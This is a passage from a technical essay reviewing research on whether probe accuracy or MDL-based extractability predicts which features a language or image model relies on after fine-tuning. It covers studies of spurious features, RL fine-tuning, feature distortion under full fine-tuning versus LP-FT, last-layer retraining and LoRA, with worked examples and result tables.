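Lovering and colleagues next measured how easily a model can learn to detect each feature, which they call extractability. Accuracy measures this poorly, because a classifier may detect both the word "dog" and "dog" as the subject of "run" almost perfectly even though the first is far easier to learn. They instead used minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov introduced for probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

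Suppose Alice has sentences and their labels, Bob has only the sentences, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same classifier, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99.

Bob has no trained classifier at the start, so Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same classifier on that block, and Alice uses it to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, she sends the third block, and so on. The total is called the prequential, or online, code length:

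MDL = t₁·log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a classifier trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next block. The sum runs over every block except the first.

This invented example has 800 labels in four blocks. For simplicity, every correct label within a block gets the same probability.

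| Labels sent | Examples trained on | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.97 | 9 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | | 130 | | 319 |

With enough data, classifiers for both features might reach 99% accuracy, but the hard feature's labels still take about two and a half times as many bits to encode, because its classifier needed more examples to get to that accuracy. A low MDL therefore means high extractability.

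Voita and Titov showed how much accuracy and MDL can differ. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). By MDL, the real tags were easier to extract, taking 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the next layer, accuracy was modestly higher for the real tags (97.5%) than for the random ones (91.9%), but the random tags took more than five times as many bits.

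To compare two features, Lovering and colleagues divided one MDL by the other:

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to detect than the spurious one. In the invented example, a spurious feature of 130 bits and a target feature of 319 bits would give a ratio of 0.41. The hypothesis is that a higher ratio lets the model adopt the target feature with less evidence, that is, at a lower s-only rate.

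### A test on sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, where they could control everything. Each example was a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the training set had 200,000 examples. The spurious feature was always the presence of the symbol 2. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They tried four target features:

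| Target feature | MDL(t), kilobits | MDL(s), kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol 1 is present | 0.29 | 0.36 | about 1.25 |
| The sequence begins with a duplicate | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring symbols are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| The first and last symbols are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

The largest values are surprising because sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier would take only 200 kilobits, and using the classifier for "first and last symbols are equal" doubled that. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfit the small early blocks. An overfitted classifier makes confident mistakes, and a label to which it gave a probability of only 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to send.

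The results fit the hypothesis. When the target was the presence of the symbol 1, the network reached zero error at an s-only rate of 0.001, or 200 of 200,000 sequences. When the target was whether the first and last symbols are equal, the network kept relying on the symbol 2 even when much of the training data contradicted it.

However, the experiment has no targets of intermediate difficulty. One is slightly easier to learn than the spurious feature, and the other three are hundreds of times harder. The LSTM also started from random weights, without pretraining, so MDL here measures how fast a new network learns each rule. And the networks didn't fully learn the harder target rules. They eventually classified "both" sequences well but failed on t-only ones, as they would if they had learned to accept a sequence only when both features are present.

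### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

The experiment with pretrained models used English sentences generated from simple grammars. The target features came from three rules of English:

- Subject-verb agreement, as in the piano teachers example.
- Negative polarity, the rule that allows "no girl ever played" but not "a girl ever played".
- Filler-gap dependencies, the rule that allows "I know what you recognized" but not "I know that you recognized".

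The spurious features were simpler properties of the same sentences, such as length, tense, the presence of certain words, or whether the nouns were singular. Combining them gave 20 pairs of features, with seven for agreement, four for polarity and nine for filler-gap sentences. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 training sentences and varied the s-only rate, so a rate of 0.1% was about two sentences.

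The ratio of the spurious feature's bits to the rule's bits varied widely across the pairs. In the polarity sentences, the grammatical rule took 292 bits to detect in BERT, while whether the nouns were singular took only 15, a ratio of 0.05. In the simpler agreement sentences, the rule was easier to detect than the spurious feature, that the verb agrees with the noun immediately before it. The rule took 113 bits and the spurious feature took 305, a ratio of 2.7.

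The outcome was the lowest s-only rate at which the tuned model had a test F-score above 0.99. The F-score combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Lovering and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ, which compares only rank order, between this rate and the MDL ratio. A ρ of −1 means that a higher ratio always goes with a lower rate, and a ρ of 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

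A later version of *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* moved this outcome to an appendix and reported somewhat different correlations. It also dropped pairs for which a model could not detect both features with at least 90% accuracy, which may explain part of the change. Each cell below lists the earlier version's correlation first. The table covers the four pretrained models and an LSTM that starts from GloVe word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context.

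| Model | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 / −0.79 | 0.44 / 0.68 | −0.71 / −0.63 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 / −0.71 | 0.14 / 0.04 | −0.73 / −0.69 |
| T5 | −0.67 / −0.55 | 0.48 / 0.81 | −0.27 / −0.03 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 / −0.48 | 0.36 / 0.29 | −0.49 / −0.38 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 / −0.29 | −0.08 / −0.11 | −0.45 / −0.24 |

As expected, models needed less evidence when the spurious feature was hard to detect and, except for GPT-2, more evidence when the target feature was hard to detect. For BERT, the ratio of the two features' difficulty predicted the evidence needed clearly better than either feature's difficulty alone.

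For RoBERTa, the ratio was barely better than the spurious feature's MDL alone at predicting the evidence needed. This probably reflects the choice of pairs, because RoBERTa's target MDLs ranged only from 8 to 21 bits while its spurious ones ranged from 3 to 45, so the spurious feature accounted for most of the variation in the ratio. For T5, the target's MDL alone was a better predictor than the ratio, which the paper's hypothesis relies on. In the later version, the target's MDL had a correlation of 0.81 with the evidence needed, against −0.55 for the ratio.

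Twenty pairs is also a small sample. If the pairs were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from about −0.57 to −0.93 around BERT's −0.82, and from about −0.05 to −0.78 around GPT-2's −0.50. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since many pairs share a grammatical rule or a type of spurious feature. The outcome is also coarse, with only seven possible values.

GPT-2's result depends on the choice of outcome. The later version mainly used a less coarse outcome, the average F-score over all the s-only rates and all the kinds of test sentence. With this measure, the ratio's correlation was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the LSTM. (These are positive because a higher F-score is better.) GPT-2's correlation is strong here, but it was the weakest of the five, and not statistically significant, when the outcome was the evidence needed. For T5,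 the target's MDL alone was again a better predictor than the ratio, with a correlation of −0.91. The LSTM learned only 11 of the 20 pairs and usually needed an s-only rate of 50% to do so, which left little variation to predict.

For pairs with a high ratio, the pretrained models often got s-only sentences right even at an s-only rate of zero. Nothing in the training data favored the target feature, so the models' preference for it must have come from pretraining or from the architecture. Of the results here, this one best supports forecasting fine-tuning from the pretrained model.

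In the same paper, the transformer models could detect both features with high accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs, so nearly every feature passed the test, as in the invented table of ten concepts earlier. The later version reports that probe accuracy had "no predictive power" over which feature a model would use, whether or not the two difficult pairs were included.

The usual standard for a probe is whether it beats a baseline. Lovering and colleagues suggest instead that a model encodes a feature well enough only when the feature is as available to the model as surface properties of the text, such as which words appear. Under that standard, harmfulness in a base model would need to be about as easy to detect as the presence of alarming words.

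### Why this is not a test of linear probes

Voita and Titov trained their probes on frozen representations. Lovering and colleagues instead computed MDL by training a classifier "without freezing any parameters", so each retraining updated BERT as well as the classifier on top of it. Each of their MDL values therefore comes from a series of short fine-tuning runs on growing amounts of data, not from a linear probe.

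The experiment shows that a model that learns feature s quickly in one fine-tuning run and feature t slowly in another will tend to follow s in a third run where both are available. This is useful, but much less surprising than a prediction from frozen activations would be.

The overlap with the final task is even closer for the target feature. In the grammar experiments, Lovering and colleagues measured MDL(t) by training a model to tell "both" sentences from s-only ones, because they often could not write t-only sentences. Fine-tuning requires the same distinction, and at an s-only rate of 50%, these two kinds of sentence make up three quarters of the fine-tuning set. MDL(t) therefore nearly measures how fast the model learns the final task when it has plenty of evidence, so it should have some predictive power. This may be why the target's MDL alone was such a good predictor for T5.

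On the artificial sequences, where both methods are possible, the direct method and the substitute ranked the four targets in the same order. For the hardest target, though, the direct method gave 607 kilobits and the substitute gave 398.

Training the whole model has an advantage, because a short fine-tuning run is affected by feature scale, the optimiser and everything the later layers do with a feature, which a linear probe's accuracy doesn't capture. The MDL ratio may predict well because it includes these effects. If so, the correlation with a frozen linear probe would be weaker by an unknown amount. The finding that accuracy had no predictive power may not apply to frozen linear probes either, because it also comes from classifiers that could update the whole model. A frozen linear probe has less freedom, so its accuracy might vary more between features and be more informative.

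Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes use. Some third property, such as how often a pattern appears in ordinary text, could make a feature both easy to detect and more likely to be used by the tuned model. They propose testing for causation by first training the model on an intermediate task that makes the target feature easier to extract, such as parsing, and then checking whether the model needs less evidence during the final fine-tuning. If it did, this would support a causal link much more strongly than a correlation across 20 pairs.

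The experiment also can't test the direction prediction, because it only measured which sentences the tuned models got right. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "may not uncover new features" when the one it needs is hard to extract, but this is also a claim about behaviour. All the transformer models could learn the target feature in isolation, so the difficulty arose because an easier feature had already reduced the error.

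### The same test with reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and receives a reward for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in this setting at a small scale.

They used a GPT-2 model further trained on film reviews. Each prompt was the beginning of a review with a few characters or words added in front, and the model had to continue it. The reward was higher for positive text when the target feature was present and for negative text when it was absent. A separate classifier scored how positive the text was, and they rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1. For the reward training, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves the model in small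 steps. As before, t-only prompts appeared only in testing.

They measured MDL(s) and MDL(t) much as Lovering and colleagues had, and averaged the results over five training runs of the probe. The table's last column gives the s-only rate at which the model first got a high reward on s-only prompts.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Prompt starts with a dash | 0.19 | 0.5 |
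| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, after a hash if both appear | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, before a hash if both appear | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Prompt starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The order matches the hypothesis. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the model got high rewards on s-only prompts without any s-only examples in training. When the ratio was below 1, the model needed more evidence as the ratio fell. Cruz and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the ratio and the reward when the training data contained no evidence. They found similar patterns with a larger GPT-2 and with a task about toxic text. For the larger model, however, they reused the smaller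 model's MDL values because their hardware was limited.

The table is less convincing than it looks. Only three tasks needed any evidence, and the ratios for two of them, 0.57 and 0.65, each have an uncertainty of 0.05, so their order could be due to chance.

The entry of 0.5 for counting spaces may not show that the model learned the target feature at all. At that rate, its reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Half the training prompts were then s-only and a quarter were "neither", so negative text was the right answer for three quarters of them. A model that always writes negative text gets a high reward on s-only prompts while ignoring both features. This outcome is not surprising, because Cruz and colleagues designed the target to be practically impossible to extract, but the task should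 count as a failure to learn the target, not as a success that took a lot of evidence.

The results on t-only prompts were mixed. In the easiest task, the model relied on the target even with no s-only examples. In the task with ratings, more s-only examples led to higher rewards on t-only prompts. In most of the others, adding s-only examples didn't reliably teach the model how to respond when the target appeared alone. Cruz and colleagues think the model may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt it saw, or picked up the wrong feature. The rule "write positive text only if both features are present" would have earned full reward on every training prompt, so no number of s-only examples could have ruled it out. A forecast that a model will use a feature needs to specify whether the model will use it when it appears alone or only in combination with another feature.

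They also discarded training runs in which the model failed to get a high reward on "neither" prompts. They argued that training had not converged in those runs, and that practitioners normally keep only models that improve on the original. This is reasonable, but the correlations therefore describe only successful runs, and a developer making a forecast doesn't yet know whether the run will succeed. The filter also keeps the always-negative models, because negative text is the correct response to a "neither" prompt.

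In a simpler test, Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer with reinforcement learning on sequences of ten digits, using the same four target rules as the LSTM experiment. The ratio for "first and last are equal" was 0.29, compared with about 0.001 for the LSTM. With only ten possible digits instead of 50,000 symbols, and a different kind of network, the rule was much easier relative to spotting a 2. Extractability therefore depends on the feature, the model and the dataset, and a ratio from one setting may not carry over to another. The prediction still held within the new setting. At an s-only rate of 0.1, the model scored above 0.9 when the target was the presence of a 1, but not when it was matching first and last digits.

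### Availability against predictivity

In the experiments so far, the researchers measured how easy each feature was and then looked for a correlation. Researchers can also set the difficulty directly, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Their networks were not pretrained language models, so the work is evidence about how networks learn in general.

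Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. Each example in the artificial data has a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, two numbers that tend to have the same sign as the label. Here, a feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label's. In all the experiments on this data, the core feature's predictivity was 0.9 and the shortcut's was the same or lower.

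The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a vector x with 100 entries:

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and the amplifications α_s and α_c set how far x moves along each. This is feature scale applied to the network's input. Hermann and colleagues could also pass a feature through several random nonlinear layers to make it harder to recover, but most of their experiments varied only the ratio α_s/α_c.

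To see which feature a trained network used, they tested it on a grid of 900 points covering combinations of z_s and z_c, including many where the features disagree. They defined the network's reliance on the shortcut as:

reliance = (2/n)·(|Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)|)

Here n is the number of grid points and ŷ is the network's decision at each one, 0 or 1. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1. Some reliance on the shortcut can be rational because the shortcut carries information. So they subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier, which can be calculated exactly for this data, and called the difference the shortcut bias.

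When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied mainly on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, the best possible classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. The networks relied on the shortcut more than this classifier would, and this reliance increased with depth.

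Linear models, by contrast, showed little bias towards available features, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce the bias. Using some simplifying approximations, Hermann and colleagues also proved that extremely wide two-layer networks have this bias when they use ReLU units but not when they are linear.

This fits the two-feature calculation in the previous section, where scale determined the outcome only if the features always agreed or training stopped early. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is sometimes wrong when the other is right, so a linear classifier trained for long enough reaches the same best solution regardless of the amplification.

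Because a probe is linear, it should show little of this bias. Given two features of a base model's activations, a probe will mostly rely on the one that predicts the label better, while a deep nonlinear network fine-tuned on the same labels may rely on the one that is easier to use. This is a reason to expect probe accuracy to mispredict which feature fine-tuning favours, and fitting the probe more carefully would not fix the problem.

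The bias also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the shortcut and core features, and trained a ResNet-18 on the pictures. The network relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. With an availability ratio of 4, it was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour was the less reliable guide to the label.

Hermann and colleagues also describe an earlier result more favourable to probes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image models on pairs of features that predicted the label equally well. The trained models tended to represent one feature more strongly, usually the one that was more linearly decodable before training. Decodability can therefore forecast which of two features a network will favour, at least when the features are equally reliable and differ enough in decodability. Those networks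 started from random weights, where many features are presumably hard to decode. In the pretrained transformers of Lovering and colleagues, nearly all of the planted features could be decoded with high accuracy, so accuracy differed too little between them to be much use for forecasting.

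## Linear probing, full fine-tuning and distorted features

The planted-feature experiments recorded which feature a tuned model followed, but not how training changed the features inside it. Researchers working on image classifiers have studied those changes more often, largely because they have to choose between two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new output layer, the head, while full fine-tuning trains the network and the head together. The head is a linear probe in the sense used so far, except that it is trained on the task's own labels.

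Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that full fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, and explained this with a small linear model. In this model, one can calculate how fine-tuning changes a feature that a probe decodes perfectly.

### Where the gradient sends the features

The model computes vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x, with d numbers, into k features, and the head v combines these into one output. For a training example with target y, the error is r = y − vᵀBx and the loss is r². If the entry of B in row i and column j grows slightly, the output grows by vᵢxⱼ times as much, so the derivative of the loss is −2r·vᵢxⱼ. Gradient descent steps the opposite way. With all the training inputs stacked as the rows of X and their targets in Y, B therefore moves in proportion to:

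2v(Y − XBᵀv)ᵀX

Kumar and colleagues give this expression as the gradient, but it has the sign of a gradient descent step. Everything after v is a single row vector, the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its error.

At each step, then, the activation Bx of any input x can only move parallel to the current head, regardless of which direction carried the feature before. How far it moves depends on how much x overlaps with the weighted sum of training inputs, so an input perpendicular to every training input keeps its activation. This uneven change is the source of feature distortion, and it causes trouble because the same head has to work for both changed and unchanged features.

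### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the true answer is always 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Pretraining has produced one feature, B = (0.8, 0.6), which matches this rule exactly. The only training input is (1, 0), with the label 0.8.

Linear probing keeps B fixed, so fitting the training data requires 0.8v = 0.8, which gives a head of v = 1. The model then computes the true function, so it correctly outputs 0.6 for the input (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

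Full fine-tuning trains B and the head v together, starting from a head of zero. The second weight of B stays at 0.6 because the training input has a zero in that position. The first weight b and the head v each change at a rate proportional to the other, with the same factor, so b² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.64. Training stops when vb = 0.8, where the model fits its training example perfectly. Solving the two equations gives b ≈ 1.087 and v ≈ 0.736. The feature is now (1.087, 0.6), which is 24% longer than before and 8 degrees closer to the training input. For the input (0, 1), the model gives 0.736 × 0.6 = 0.44 instead of 0.6.

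Other starting heads give other results:

| Starting head | Final feature | Final head | Change in length | Rotation | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.087, 0.6) | 0.736 | +24% | 8° towards the training input | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | (1.009, 0.6) | 0.793 | +17% | 6° towards it | 0.48 |
| 1 (from linear probing) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | none | none | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.425, 0.6) | 1.882 | −26% | 18° away from it | 1.13 |

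In every row, the probe had perfect accuracy before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then made the features grow and rotate, left them unchanged, or made them shrink and rotate, depending only on the head.

The 8-degree rotation was in the input direction that the feature responds to. With a single feature, the activation is one number, so it has no direction that could rotate. The direction prediction is about directions in activation space, so testing it requires at least two activation dimensions.

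Suppose a concept is +1 or −1, the corresponding activation is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the label equals the concept. If the head starts at zero, training first points it along (1, 0), then stretches the activations along the same line to ±(1.27, 0), which is pure amplification. If the head starts at (0, 1), perpendicular to the concept, the activations end at about ±(1.10, 0.46), which is 19% longer and rotated 22.5 degrees from the original direction. If training continues until the output reaches 5, as cross-entropy would encourage, the rotation grows to 39 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random head starts almost perpendicular to the concept.

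### The theorem and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues generalised the example in Theorem 3.3, which puts a floor under the error of a fine-tuned model on shifted data, meaning test data unlike the training data. It has several conditions:

- The feature extractor and the head are linear, and training minimises squared error in vanishingly small steps.
- The training inputs span fewer than d − k of the d input dimensions, while the shifted data reach all of them.
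- No combination of the pretrained features responds only to directions inside the span of the training inputs.
- The pretrained features lie within a distance ε of the ideal ones.

The floor on the fine-tuned model's error rises with the misalignment between the starting head and the ideal head, and it falls as ε grows. With perfect features and a random or zero head, linear probing has no error on shifted data, but the fine-tuned model has some throughout training, so early stopping can't eliminate it.

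The proof combines the two facts from the gradient. Features outside the training span never change, so the model can be right there only if its head gets close to the ideal one. But if the head starts far from the ideal one, moving it there also changes the features inside the span, by a matrix version of the b² − v² rule. Those features then no longer suit the ideal head, so the model is wrong either inside or outside the span.

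In the worked case, the theorem's lower bound is close to the actual error. If shifted inputs vary equally in all directions with variance 1, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.15, and the actual error is 0.158. The case needs a third, unused input number to meet the theorem's condition on dimensions, but adding it changes none of the results.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that when the pretrained features are slightly wrong, full fine-tuning beats linear probing on data like the training data, because it can correct the features there. This trade-off suggested a compromise, LP-FT, which trains the head alone first and then updates everything. Their proof that LP-FT avoids the damage from full fine-tuning covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone is enough. The evidence for LP-FT with imperfect features is experimental.

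### Ten kinds of shifted images

Kumar and colleagues took image networks pretrained by several methods, adapted them to six datasets, and tested them on ten datasets with shifted distributions. In one experiment, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of things. In another, which used the Living-17 dataset, the training images for the class "bear" showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed polar bears and brown bears.

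| Method | Average accuracy, data like the training set | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest on the sketch task, where full fine-tuning scored 55.5% on shifted images and linear probing scored 79.7%. To check the effect of early stopping, the experimenters used the shifted test data to choose each method's stopping point and learning rate. Full fine-tuning still scored lower, at 61.3% compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

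The theory also predicts when fine-tuning should beat linear probing, and the results matched. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted Living-17 images, compared with 66% for linear probing. Fine-tuning also did better when the shifted images closely resembled the training images, scoring 92.3% to linear probing's 82.7% on a recollected version of the CIFAR-10 image set.

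The measurements of the features themselves support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's activation moved during full fine-tuning. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is well outside the measurement error and has the predicted sign. But the shifted images still moved 89% as far, whereas in the linear model inputs perpendicular to the training data don't move at all. This isn't surprising, because the training and shifted images of a class such as bears have a lot in common. Under LP-FT both distances fell to about 0.001. The distances also don't show whether a feature grew or changed direction, so they don't test the direction prediction.

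### A better probe leaves less to amplify

LP-FT protects the features because a well-trained head makes only small errors, and those errors drive the changes to the features. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked this out for classifiers in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*. To a first approximation, each training step changes an activation by the product of three factors: a slowly changing kernel that depends on the network below, the sensitivity of the head, and the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. They call this gap energy, and they prove that the average distance the features move is at most a constant times the average energy at the start of fine-tuning.

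They varied how long they trained the head before training the rest of the network with it. After very long head training, the features hardly moved. With little or no head training, they changed unpredictably. Only a moderate amount produced changes that look like amplification, with the features stretching in roughly their original direction and separating the classes better.

Ren and colleagues then swapped heads between seven such runs, giving 49 combinations of head and network. Heads from other runs failed on networks whose own heads had trained little, but mostly worked on the rest. The swap resembles applying a base-model probe to a fine-tuned model, and the failures suggest that strong adaptation rearranges the features. The experiment used a small network and handwritten digits.

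Probe accuracy alone doesn't determine the amount of energy. In one experiment, the head on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 classified 100% of its training images correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then turned the average activations by about 11 degrees (a cosine of 0.983). Ren and colleagues repeated the run with label smoothing, which trains the head to give slightly uncertain answers and so leaves some error. The head again reached 100% on the same frozen features, but the activations turned by about 19 degrees, and accuracy after fine-tuning was 97.9%, up from 97.6% in the first run.

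The size of the head also affects how much fine-tuning changes the features, as Tomihari and Sato (2024) found with RoBERTa in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They treat fine-tuning as a small, nearly linear change around the starting weights. In that approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the size of the head, while the part of the output change that comes through the features is proportional to the square of that size. A larger head can therefore correct the output with less movement of the features. On a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, linear probing increased the head's norm 40-fold, from 0.78 to 31. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled heads before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Multiplying a head by a constant doesn't change which class it picks,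 so its accuracy doesn't reflect this effect.

If a developer trains the probe first and uses it as the starting head for fine-tuning, high probe accuracy is a reason to expect *less* amplification, because less error remains to drive it. With a zero or random head, the starting error is about the same no matter how decodable the concept is.

LP-FT may also only postpone the damage. In the small networks of *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, LP-FT did well in the first epochs and then degraded the pretrained features about as much as full fine-tuning. The paper measures this by refitting the output weights on the original pretraining task and checking the error, in effect probing for the old knowledge. Training the layers at very different speeds caused almost no damage, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights also kept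 the damage low. The new task needed a feature that pretraining had not supplied, which is probably why the probed head couldn't remove the error.

### Features that stay decodable but go unused

Small feature changes don't guarantee that the tuned model relies on the right feature. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested this with "domino" images that join a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture always determined the label, and the digit, which was much simpler to recognise, matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. After adapting an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, they evaluated it on pictures from a different collection with digits paired at random, so a model that relied on the digit would do badly.

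| Method | Digit matches 95% | Digit matches 99% | Digit matches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

The probe's 77% accuracy shows that a linear classifier could already read the picture's content from the frozen network. After full fine-tuning on the same data, the model relied mostly on the digit instead. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of reliance on the picture, as Hermann and colleagues' results on artificial data would suggest.

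LP-FT helped because it started from a head that used the picture. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that if the probed head already gets a low loss from the simple feature, the gradients may never reach the directions that carry the complex one. In the linear model, this happens because activations move along the current head.

Their results on ordinary image sets also count against treating low distortion as a goal in itself. They compared activations before and after adaptation using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the pattern of similarities between inputs is unchanged. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning changed the activations most (a CKA of 0.68, against 0.79 for LP-FT), yet it was more accurate on corrupted images (74% against 69%) and better calibrated. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so it is a poor measure of whether a given direction grew or turned.

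A feature that full fine-tuning neglects may still be present in the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned networks on data with misleading shortcuts, then replaced the head with a new one trained on a small balanced set in which the shortcut didn't work. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 74.9% on the group of images where it did worst. Retraining only the head raised this to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%.

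The effect also appeared in language tasks. With BERT, retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% at detecting toxic comments, where the shortcut was mentions of particular groups of people, and from 65.9% to 74.7% at judging how two sentences relate, where the shortcut was negation words.

So a feature can be decodable after fine-tuning even though the head gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't probe for the birds before fine-tuning or compare directions, so their result is equally consistent with fine-tuning having preserved, amplified or rebuilt the feature. They also couldn't decode the real feature well when it was a photograph of a car or truck and a very simple digit predicted the label perfectly. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in medical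 data that retraining the head can help the worst-off groups but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### LoRA and larger models

Many developers now fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The rank r, often 8 or 16, is their shared inner dimension. One matrix, A, starts with random values, and the other starts at zero.

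Tomihari and Sato proved that, in the linear model, one epoch of LoRA changes the features in much the same way as full fine-tuning, up to a constant factor. But the result holds only with a certain probability, and their formula for that probability gives zero or less for any rank below 38, so the theorem gives no guarantee at common ranks. In their measurements on RoBERTa, the two methods still matched closely.

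The gap matters for distortion because LoRA's first steps can move inputs that are perpendicular to the training inputs. The first update multiplies the ordinary gradient by AᵀA, where A is a random matrix that projects inputs into r dimensions. Two perpendicular inputs x and x′ are usually no longer perpendicular after this projection. If x is a training input and x′ has the same length, x′ typically moves about 1/√r as far as x (a quarter as far at rank 16), in either the same or the opposite direction at random. LoRA may therefore spread a small, random version of the change to inputs that full fine-tuning would leave unchanged.

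In practice LoRA still tends to stay closer to the base model than full fine-tuning does. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that instruction tuning with LoRA shifts the model's word choices less, and mostly in places such as the openings of sentences. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) builds adapters for several LLaMA models so that a layer's output stays nearly the same on activations that carry pretrained knowledge. That guarantee depends on the layer receiving the same activations as before, which it may not once earlier layers have changed.

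A small change may still introduce new directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. It reports that, by three different measures, the features of LoRA adapters occupy a subspace distinct from that of the base model's features, and that changing the rank did not alter this. At face value, this is evidence against the direction prediction for LoRA. But a difference between two whole sets of features doesn't show what happened to a particular concept that a probe had found. An adapter could add new directions while also strengthening an old one.

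A stronger pretrained signal may not make adaptation easier. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) finds that the signal can slow LoRA down in a solvable model, and reports the same qualitative pattern in experiments with transformers.

### When the output layer comes from pretraining

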